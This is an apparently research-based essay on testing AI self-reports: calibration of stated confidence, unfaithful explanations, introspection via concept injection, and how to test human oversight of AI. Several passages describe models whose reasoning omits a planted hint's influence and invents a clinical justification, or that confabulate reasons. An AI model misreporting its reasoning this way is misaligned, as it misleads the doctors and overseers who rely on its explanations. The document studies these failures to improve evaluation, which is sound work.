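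| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but five others had a lower calibration error. The leaders differ by about as much as results vary between runs, so their exact order means little. A more informative comparison is with a baseline that assigns the same confidence to every answer. Relative to that baseline, the volunteer's confidence cut the Brier score in half, Claude's cut it by 44% and Gemini's by 28%. Gemini matched Claude's Brier score by getting more answers right, while Claude's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Flash-Lite's confidence was worse than the baseline, although Flash-Lite is newer than most of the models tested.

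The better models did well partly by recognising the unanswerable questions. They usually stated 25% confidence on these, the chance of guessing one of four options, but were right more often than that. Recognising such questions is useful, but it is easier than spotting a mistake in one's own arithmetic.

Question difficulty has a large effect on calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on the hardest sets and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known that people show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy, so it falls less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

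LifeEval is a test designed to separate difficulty from subject matter. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person died, and states how likely the guess is to be within a given number of years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. On average, models put the chance of being within one year at 34.2%, when it was 9.6%. They put the chance of being within twenty years at 80.5%, when it was 92.0%.

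A tester could exploit this by asking about twice as many twenty-year questions as one-year questions. The two errors would then cancel, and average confidence would match average accuracy. Calibration error would still reveal the problem as long as the two kinds of answer fell in different confidence bands. Any single figure for "the model's overconfidence" therefore depends on the mix of questions.

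The five models on LifeEval that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six that don't, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. But greater ability doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a much smaller model on the same 300 questions, but its calibration error was 0.248, against 0.125 for the smaller model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers, while the confidence stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 was more widely spread.

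### What training can change

Models are likely overconfident partly because developers don't train them to avoid it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most tests give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores best by guessing. Human raters may also prefer answers that sound sure.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tried rewarding accurate confidence directly. Their model answered factual questions and stated a probability p that each answer was right. It earned 2p − p² for a right answer and lost p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is largest when p equals q. That maximum is q², so the model also gains by getting more answers right, and can't do well by giving bad answers with low confidence.

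| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Share of wrong answers given with over 70% confidence | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The model's accuracy had barely improved, but it now almost never gave wrong answers with high confidence. It was also doing more than stating its average accuracy, because a constant confidence of 35.8% would have scored 0.230, well above the model's 0.166 (lower is better).

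*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), is less encouraging about the same reward. Before training, the three models they examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one answer in twenty, even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does, and Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that says "30%" once in 1,000 answers therefore gets almost no training signal to say it more often, even where 30% would be the right confidence.

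Training Qwen3-8B, an open model, with this reward reduced its calibration error but didn't raise its AUROC. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used high numbers until the average roughly matched its success rate. On a hard set of mathematical problems, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The final comparison is more favourable to the method. Across eight mathematical tests, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.824, against 0.719 for the original. The paper's own remedy adds a step before reinforcement learning, in which the model imitates answers labelled with a full range of confidence values. Each label gives equal weight to how often the model solved that question and whether the particular answer was right. Adding this step raised AUROC to 0.863 and reduced calibration error to 0.086,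 compared with 0.145 for reinforcement learning alone.

A fall in calibration error isn't enough, because stated confidence can become more realistic on average while becoming less useful for finding mistakes. This happened with the imitation step alone on general questions, which were unlike the mathematics used in training. Calibration error fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612.

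### Recalibration on held-out answers

A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its numbers afterwards. This takes a set of answers that someone has marked, a rule fitted to them, and a separate set on which to test the rule. Three kinds of rule are common, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives formulas for them:

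- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant T. If T is 5.4, a stated 90% becomes 60%.
- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.
- Isotonic regression replaces stated values with observed rates, merging neighbouring groups wherever the rate would otherwise fall as confidence rises.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted corrections on half the answers and tested them on the other half. For a small Llama model on factual questions, temperature scaling cut calibration error from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.008. This is probably because temperature scaling pulls every number towards 50% but never past it, so it can't correct a model that states 90% and is right a fifth of the time. The fitting doesn't take much data. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 marked answers were enough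 for a large improvement on mathematical questions, with confidence calculated from word probabilities.

Isotonic regression on the conjectures would turn ChatGPT's five bands into 5%, 5%, 18%, 33% and 33%, and lower the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.084. This overstates the improvement, because the same 87 problems are used to fit the correction and to test it. Even so, predicting 10.3% for every problem would give a score of 0.093, so nearly all the improvement comes from knowing how rarely the model succeeds rather than from the differences between its stated probabilities.

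None of these rules can rank a right answer above a wrong one if the model gave the wrong one higher confidence. *Provable Limits* makes this point for Platt scaling, and the corrected numbers kept the original order in all 22 of its combinations of model and task. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling and a similar method tended to move scores into a narrow range near the average success rate, and treats this as a drawback. But the narrow range may be accurate. If answers stated at 70% and 95% are right about equally often, their corrected numbers should be close together.

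### Answering only when confident

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) observes that calibrated confidence prevents mistakes only if someone acts on it. The simplest way to act on it is to let a system answer only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold and pass all other questions to a person. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 questions and states 95% confidence on 400 of them, 80% on 300, 60% on 200 and 40% on 100.

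| Lowest confidence accepted | Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 220 of 1,000 | 22.0% |
| 60% | 90% | 160 of 900 | 17.8% |
| 80% | 70% | 80 of 700 | 11.4% |
| 95% | 40% | 20 of 400 | 5.0% |

A second system with the same accuracy states 78% confidence in every answer. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its user can only accept all the answers, with a 22% error rate, or none.

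A third system ranks its answers as the first does but states confidence of 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% for the four groups. Its user could get the results in any row of the table by choosing the right threshold. But a user who accepted every answer above 95%, expecting at most 5% to be wrong, would find that 22% were wrong. Recalibration would fix this problem, but it wouldn't help the user of the second system.

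This trade-off can depend heavily on how confidence is measured. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on science questions. When confidence was based on the average probability of the words in an answer, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions if its user would tolerate 10% errors. The share rose to 46.3% when confidence was based on the model's check of its own answer. The gain was much smaller on questions about common misconceptions, where another way of using word probabilities worked better than the self-check.

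### Whether corrected confidence is still a self-report

Suppose a model states 90% confidence, but a correction fitted to past answers lowers this to 60%, which is all the user sees. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the original number is just more generated text, since a language model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. Any calibration is then "imposed from outside". On this view, the 60% describes the record used to correct the model and is not a self-report.

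Experiments suggest that this goes too far, at least for some models. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's internal activity just before it began an answer accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the confidence it later stated, and interfering with that activity did not affect the stated number. Activity just after the answer accounted for about 75% and helped determine the number. The number seems to come from an assessment of how well the answer fits the question, which is roughly what a confidence report should reflect. Guo and colleagues likewise found signs that the training they used had sharpened a signal the model already had.

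According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the stated confidence of models with three to nine billion parameters is close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong, even though their internal activity carries information about which answers are correct. Adjusting the stated confidence afterward can't recover that information.

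A corrected number therefore takes the order of the answers from the model and their level from the marked answers. How much of the corrected number is a self-report depends on how much the model's ordering contributes. In the conjecture example, very little of it was a self-report, and for a system that always states the same confidence, none of it would be.

A reliabilist would say that a standard can ignore whether calibration comes from the model or from a correction applied to its stated confidence, because the process being measured includes both. That seems right where answers can be marked, provided the standard requires discrimination (higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones) as well as calibration. Requiring a clearly better Brier score than a constant forecast would get would exclude numbers that come entirely from the correction, without anyone having to settle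 what the model's "90%" meant. The standard would also have to treat the correction as part of the product, since a correction fitted to an old version of a model may be wrong for the new one.

A standard requiring stated confidence to match the rate of correct answers would still accept confidence that had nothing to do with the model's internal processes. A separate program that read the question and answer might rank the answers just as well, in which case the model's number would be a good guess that an outside observer could also make. A hospital deciding which answers to check has little reason to care where the number comes from, but it should still compare the model with such a program. If the program does as well, the hospital could use it instead, and the confidence figure would no longer come from a model whose training may have rewarded it for sounding sure.

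## Whether reports about reasoning, inner states and habits can be checked

Besides stating their confidence, models make claims about their habits ("I tend to be cautious"), their reasoning ("I chose this diagnosis because of the fever") and their inner states ("I feel uneasy"). These claims get harder to check in that order.

### Asking models about their habits

Early comparisons of self-reports with behaviour used human personality questionnaires, so a poor match might have meant only that human traits don't suit language models. To rule this out, Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He asked each model every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and answers to questions on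 the same trait were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was at least .93 for each trait).

Contreras then wrote 20 everyday requests that allowed the models to show these traits, and collected five responses per request from each model. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses, and three AI judges rated all of them. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

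| Trait | A high scorer | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
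| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

A correlation of .09 means self-reports account for less than 1% of the variation in people's ratings. The ratings were noisy, but Contreras estimates they were reliable enough to allow correlations between .55 and .78. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because people rated it more consistently than any other trait and largely agreed with the AI judges. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports rated it slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

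With only 25 models, the figure for any one trait is imprecise. For example, the interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70. The interval for the mean is much narrower, from −.07 to .18.

The responsiveness figures are a reason for caution about using AI judges to validate self-reports. The self-reports had a correlation of .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings, so a developer who relied on the judges might conclude that the self-reports were fairly good. Contreras calls this difference suggestive, since it rests on a single test that only just reached significance (p = .04).

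Models may also interpret the questionnaire's five-point scale differently, much as one person's "often" is another's "sometimes". Self-reports could then fail to rank models correctly even if each model's answers followed changes in its own behaviour. A researcher could test whether the answers follow such changes by altering a model's habits and asking it again. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then described their code as insecure. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that the models may have learned to associate such code with that description from their original training text.

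Self-reports are an inefficient way to learn about habits. The questionnaire took 9,000 answers from each model, whereas the behavioural test took 100 responses and some human raters. A standard for a model's caution can require the behavioural test instead.

### Planting a cue to test an explanation

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer by asking it the same question with and without a misleading hint. If the hint changes the answer, a good explanation should include the hint's effect.

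Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used this method on models trained to reason in fewer words, which makes them cheaper to run. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They added a hint favouring a wrong option, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", to each of 150 medical questions. Another model then read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer.

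The judge found that Qwen3-8B's reasoning ignored the hint in 6% of the answers that matched it, and in 40% after the heaviest training for short reasoning. One question concerned a 15-year-old who became rigid and feverish after surgery. The correct treatment was dantrolene, but the hint said that doctors usually choose cyproheptadine. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine. The original gave the hint as its reason, while the retrained version made a clinical case for the drug. A doctor reading the second explanation could not tell that the hint had changed the answer.

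In another kind of failure, Qwen3-4B's reasoning sometimes presented its conclusion as based on clinical grounds and mentioned the hint only as agreeing with that conclusion. Counting how often a model mentions the hint would miss these cases. Their share rose from 11% to 37% after the heaviest training.

A model may choose the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Suppose it chooses that answer 10% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for about 40 of every 50 matching answers, and reasoning that leaves it out may be accurate in the other ten. A fair test must also include hints that made no difference, or a model could pass by citing the hint every time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a combined score that allows for both problems. On this score, Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62 after the heaviest training, but most of the milder training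 lowered models' scores by 0.1 or less. When the hint was the user's own opinion, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08.

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had other models predict answers with and without the explanation, and calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

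For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30% of the possible improvement. Using patients' records, Olmo3-7B originally predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others. Its explanations gave glucose as the deciding factor, and reading them produced a gain of 76.7%. After one form of training for short reasoning, it predicted diabetes for 91% of patients with diabetic levels, about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its explanations still emphasised glucose, but the gain fell to 11.8%. The explanations had become less accurate mainly because the model's behaviour had become less consistent.

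Planting a cue tests only whether a model mentions that cue. A model that always reports following a colleague's opinion might still never mention that an applicant's surname influenced it. A standard for explanations of loan decisions would therefore have to list the influences that matter, such as signs of ethnicity, and require testers to plant them.

### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also plant an internal state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

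1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its internal activity just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activity recorded for many other words. What is left is a pattern that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. Add the pattern to the model's activity while it reads the question and answers. In control trials, add nothing.

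When Lindsey injected a concept at the best strength and the best layer (one of the model's successive stages of processing), Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named it in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 control trials.

Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so the likelihood ratio for a correct report is at least about 7. If injections happened half the time, such a report would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to at least 87%. But if all the other trials ended in a denial, a denial would lower the probability only to about 44%. So even in this favourable setting, "I don't detect anything" is weak evidence that there is nothing to detect. The true-positive rate may also be inflated, since it comes from the settings that worked best.

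The false-positive rate depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested any awareness of it. The rate also depends on training. In trials without an injection, models with only pretraining claimed to detect a thought about as often as they correctly named the injected thought in trials with one.

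Lindsey tried to rule out simpler explanations. The same injections did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, so they had not just made it more agreeable. The model also reported the thought before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. He made the model answer with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread beforehand, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. This claim depended on the model's earlier activity, as the causal view requires, but it was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

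### Tampering or an odd prompt

A model that reports an injected thought may have noticed only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel tested this by adding trials that replaced the injection with a strange prompt, such as one saying that the model was obsessed with a concept.

Given only the options of tampering and no tampering, Llama-3.1-70B performed roughly as Claude had, often detecting injections and rarely raising false alarms in ordinary control trials. But it also reported tampering when only the prompt was strange. This alone would be a weak objection, because a model that detected the strange prompt had no other way to report it, so the researchers added a third option, "the text was manipulated". Llama then performed near chance and chose tampering too often. Gemma-3-27B usually reported that nothing had happened, and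 Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported anything under either set of options.

Singh and his colleagues could not test whether Claude makes the same mistake, because only Anthropic can inject concepts into it. But their results show that a false-positive rate measured on ordinary prompts may not hold for strange ones. A company that wanted to use a model's reports to detect tampering would need to include strange prompts among the controls, since an attacker may well use them.

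The same paper examines another test, in which a model predicts labels derived from its own internal activity. Earlier researchers had recorded a model's activity as it read sentences, then used that activity to divide the sentences into two groups. They showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

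But many of the sentences described right or wrong actions, and the labels may largely have reflected this difference. A reader could then label the sentences without knowing anything about the model's activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that a simple classifier with access only to the input did about as well as the model. When they built the labels so that the meaning of a sentence was no help, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always guessing the commoner label. (The new labels may have depended on patterns that play little part in the model's behaviour, so this failure doesn't show that it has no access to states that matter more.)

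### Whether an outsider could do as well

The classifier is an outsider that matches a model's knowledge of itself. In a similar comparison for people, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people often gave wrong explanations for their own behaviour, and that observers who knew only the situation tended to give the same explanations. The people seemed to rely on common ideas about why anyone would behave that way.

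A system has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report the fact better than an equally informed outsider. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing two measures of a model's preferences between words or sentences. The direct measure comes from the probabilities the model assigns. For two possible next words after a text C, it is

log P(word 1 | C) − log P(word 2 | C).

The other measure comes from asking the model which word is the better continuation. If model A has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of model B, even if B is almost identical to A. The comparison needs a near-identical model because A's answers would match its own probabilities better than those of a very different model even without privileged access.

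Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Once they allowed for similarity between models, a model's answers predicted the probabilities it used when writing no better than they predicted another model's. On grammar, both the answers and the probabilities usually favored the grammatical sentence, but the correlation between the preferences they showed never exceeded .25, even within a single model.

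*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable result. Models had to predict, for example, a particular word in their own reply to a prompt, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021). But the other models, such as Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4o, were not near-identical copies of the model they were predicting, so their lower similarity to it could explain the advantage.

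The two tests also concern different things. A model might be able to predict its choice in a dilemma but not the probabilities it assigns to words, just as people can often say what they will order in a restaurant but not how they recognise a face. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might do better.

A report can be grounded in the state it describes even if it fails a test of privileged access. If you say you're hungry, your hunger may have caused you to say so, even though a friend who knows you skipped lunch might have guessed it just as reliably. The test measures how much a report adds to what others could work out, which helps in deciding whether to ask the model at all.

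### Training a preference and looking inside

Atkinson and colleagues created a case in which they knew what a good report would say. They invented 100 characters, each with preferences about five features of a product. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and less about its price. The value of an option x to a character is

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

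where pᵢ is the weight the character gives to feature i, and the fraction puts each feature on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between pairs of options as each character would, without ever showing it the weights. They then estimated the weights from its choices and, in separate conversations, asked it to state them. Because the weights were random, common sense could not supply the answers.

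| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between intended weights and the model's choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness (correlation between the model's choices and its stated weights) | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model's choices improved only a little, but its self-reports went from poor to good without any training in reporting. A tester who looked only at the choices would have had little reason to expect this. Model size seems to matter, since models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to make the choices, but their reports tended to run opposite to those choices.

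The researchers then asked whether they could recognise accurate reporters without checking their reports. They trained 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of its newly trained weights contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean that the patterns were the same and 0 that they were unrelated.

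This suggests that accurate reporters use some of the same internal machinery to choose and to report. Two further experiments support this. In the first, Atkinson's team switched on only the parts of each model that mattered most for one task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover their behaviour on the other task. In the second, the team trained only the early layers of a 14-billion-parameter model that otherwise reported badly. Its reports became much more accurate, perhaps because the preferences were now stored where the reporting machinery could use them.

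The method separates groups better than it separates individual models, because the scores overlap. Their standard deviations were 0.26 for accurate reporters and 0.10 for inaccurate ones. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.21 would pass about 69% of accurate reporters and 10% of inaccurate ones. An accurate reporter would be about seven times as likely to pass as an inaccurate one, but the test would still reject nearly a third of accurate reporters. Some of those rejections might be justified. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate reporter with a low score could be a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer by a route unconnected with its choices.

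In the main comparison, the accurate reporters were all built on the later version of the underlying model and the inaccurate ones all on the earlier version. Some of the difference in similarity could therefore come from other effects of the extra training.

### Ratings of mood

A mood is harder to test than a preference because no set of choices shows what the right report would be. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) look for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes contrasting states, such as happy and sad, and use its strength as a substitute for ground truth about the model's state. They had a three-billion-parameter Llama model hold 40 conversations about everyday matters and asked it after each turn to rate states such as its happiness from 0 to 9.

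The ratings it wrote hardly varied, so Martorell and Bianchi calculated an average from the probability P(i) that the model gave to each digit i:

expected rating = Σ i × P(i).

Suppose a model always writes "7", but in a gloomy conversation it gives more probability to 5 and less to 9. Its expected rating, the average weighted by those probabilities, falls even though the written rating doesn't change. Across the four states studied, expected ratings correlated with the internal measurements at 0.40 to 0.76. Artificially strengthening an internal pattern also moved the rating in the predicted direction, so the pattern and the rating were not just responding separately to the conversation.

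A user who saw only the written "7" would get almost none of this information. It's also unclear how much the result has to do with introspection. Strengthening a pattern for happiness makes cheerful words more likely in general, and high ratings may become more likely for the same reason. For introspection, Lindsey also requires that a model register its state internally before putting it into words, and he says his own experiments give only indirect evidence of that. Martorell and Bianchi, who don't claim to have measured feelings, show that a rating can follow a pattern associated with happiness. This would be useful for monitoring the pattern whether or not the model feels anything.

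### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way to make reports about experience more informative. Developers would train a model on many questions about itself whose answers they can check, while avoiding training that rewards particular answers about feelings. Perez and Long hoped the model would learn to answer using its own internal states, and that this skill would carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether it is in distress. To see if the training had worked, they would look for signs such as consistent answers across contexts and between similar models, and internal evidence that supports those answers.

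Some evidence supports the proposal. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did better than other models trained on the same facts. In the experiment with fictional characters, a model trained only on choices gave accurate reports, so a model can sometimes report things about itself without being trained to report them. But those reports concerned the same preferences that the model had just learned to act on. Accurate reports of preferences about washing machines give much less reason to trust a model's reports of distress.

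The model may learn to answer as an outsider would. Developers can check an answer only against evidence outside the model's report, and the model may learn to reason from similar evidence. For example, it could correctly predict that it will do badly at long multiplication because it has read that language models do. Learning to do this wouldn't help it report distress. Developers could reduce this risk by choosing questions that outsiders can't answer, such as questions about random preferences or injected concepts.

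There may also be no general skill of self-report, so a model that learned to report its preferences very well could still report its moods very badly. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best when he injected them about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. When he instead used injections to make it accept a word he had put in its response as its own, they worked best only slightly past halfway. He concludes that the two tasks involve different mechanisms.

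A model that could detect all its internal states might still describe them in the wrong words. Suppose a model has a state that makes it avoid repetitive tasks, and it calls this state "pain" because that word often appears near descriptions of avoidance. Testers could correct the label, as a parent corrects a child who calls a horse a cow, only if they had independent evidence of whether the state was pain. Checking whether the model uses the word consistently wouldn't help, since it might use the wrong word every time.

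The best test would be to leave whole kinds of checkable question out of training. Developers could train a model to report its habits, confidence and preferences, then see whether it could report injected concepts without further training. They would need strange prompts among the controls and a near-identical model for comparison. They could repeat the experiment, leaving out a different kind of question each time, to see whether accuracy fell as the left-out questions became less like the ones used in training.

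If the model failed, there would be little reason to believe its reports of distress. Success would be harder to interpret. If the model passed on ten kinds of question that it had not trained on, and these were a random sample of all the kinds that matter, its failure rate across all those kinds could still be as high as about 26%. The sample wouldn't be random either, because researchers would have picked kinds of question they could check. A question about distress is also a question about feelings, and the model would have no record on those, even if it had a good record on other questions about itself.

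People sometimes trust an instrument outside the range they have tested. For example, they may use a thermometer at higher temperatures because they know how its liquid expands. Similarly, to trust a model's reports of distress because its other reports have been accurate, researchers would need to know what process produces the accurate reports and have reason to think that it also produces the reports of distress.

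Comparing a model's choices with its reports could provide part of this. If a model avoids certain tasks and says that they distress it, researchers could test whether the same internal mechanism produces both the avoidance and the statement. A positive result would be good evidence that the model's aversion causes its report, but it would not show whether the aversion feels like anything.

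## Whether oversight by people and by machines can be tested

When people can't check what a system reports about itself, they can have an overseer watch what it does. Oversight is easier to test than reports of distress, because testers can often count the overseer's mistakes on cases where they already know the right verdict. They need to count false alarms as well as misses, and to compare the result with what the system would have done unwatched. Most experiments on people working with AI leave out that comparison.

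### What effective oversight means

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce the risks of using it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an overseer who reads every output carefully but never prevents or lessens harm is not effective.

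The framework distinguishes three forms of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- Error detection: a person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy: a person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone.

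Handover, error detection and synergy need different tests. For handover, a tester could switch the system off without warning and time how long someone takes to get safely in control. Testing error detection requires outputs that the tester knows to be right or wrong. For synergy, the tester has to measure how well the person does alone, how well the system does alone and how well they do together.

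Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Overseers then need the authority and skill to intervene while an intervention can still work. Testing only whether they notice problems will overstate how much harm the oversight prevents. If an overseer notices 70% of errors but can stop only 80% of those in time, the oversight stops 56% of all errors.

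A test should also fit the overseer's job. In one of the framework's examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects reports on single patients, while a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the tool's accuracy over time. If the tool slowly gets worse, the radiologist may see nothing odd on any one day, so it would be unfair to blame the radiologist for missing the decline.

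### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether an organisation has the effective oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to check whether the overseer has had training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. The second is an experiment in which real overseers monitor the system for a set period while the experimenter records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

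Checklists are cheap, and an auditor can repeat them every year. They can immediately reveal some serious faults, such as a missing stop button. But they record conditions that might help an overseer and don't measure what the overseer achieves, so the imaginary benefits office whose overseer caught 5% of mistakes could have ticked every box.

Experiments measure what the overseer achieves, but they require people who know how to run psychological studies, and they take up the overseers' time. The results may not carry over to other settings, since overseeing a self-driving car requires hours of vigilance, while overseeing a hiring program may require moral judgement. It is also unclear how often to repeat an experiment when the system or the staff keep changing.

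Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. This would miss the worst case, in which the checklist gives a clear pass but the overseer catches almost nothing. It seems better to require an experiment wherever a missed error could do serious harm. The organisation should also commit to a pass mark beforehand, because afterwards it could defend almost any arrangement as the best possible.

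Some overseers make decisions for which no one can write down the correct answers in advance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a program that shortlists 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men for interview. The program's maker says the selection rate for the less successful group should be at least 80% of the rate for the other, and here it is 75%. But one more woman on the shortlist would have made the rates equal. An overseer who approves the list may have missed an unfair result, or may have sensibly decided that twenty people are too few to show much. A tester can't score the decision without first deciding what fairness required.

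### Planting errors

When a task has right answers, the simplest way to test an overseer is to plant errors. The tester takes outputs known to be correct, alters some of them, mixes them with the rest and records which ones the overseer rejects. The true-positive rate is the share of altered outputs rejected, and the false-positive rate is the share of unaltered outputs rejected. The test needs unaltered outputs because otherwise an overseer could pass by rejecting everything.

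Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, warn that a planted error may not resemble the mistakes models make. For example, a tester might change a dose from 5 mg to 500 mg, when the system's typical mistake is to give a sensible dose of the wrong drug. The tester could reuse the system's past mistakes instead, but someone has already noticed those, so they are probably easier to spot than average too.

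The share of planted errors also affects test results. If half the outputs in a test are wrong, overseers will soon expect errors and look for them. In their usual work they may see one error in twenty outputs, or one in a thousand, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. A short test full of errors could therefore make overseers seem much better at catching errors than they are in practice.

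A realistic test takes longer, because if one output in twenty contains an error, an overseer has to review 1,000 outputs to see 50 errors. If they catch 35, the result is still compatible with a true catch rate between about 56% and 81%. The tester could spread the planted errors over several weeks of normal work so that the overseer never knows when they are being tested, but would then need a reliable way to withdraw any missed error before someone acted on it.

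### When an overseer adds more errors than they remove

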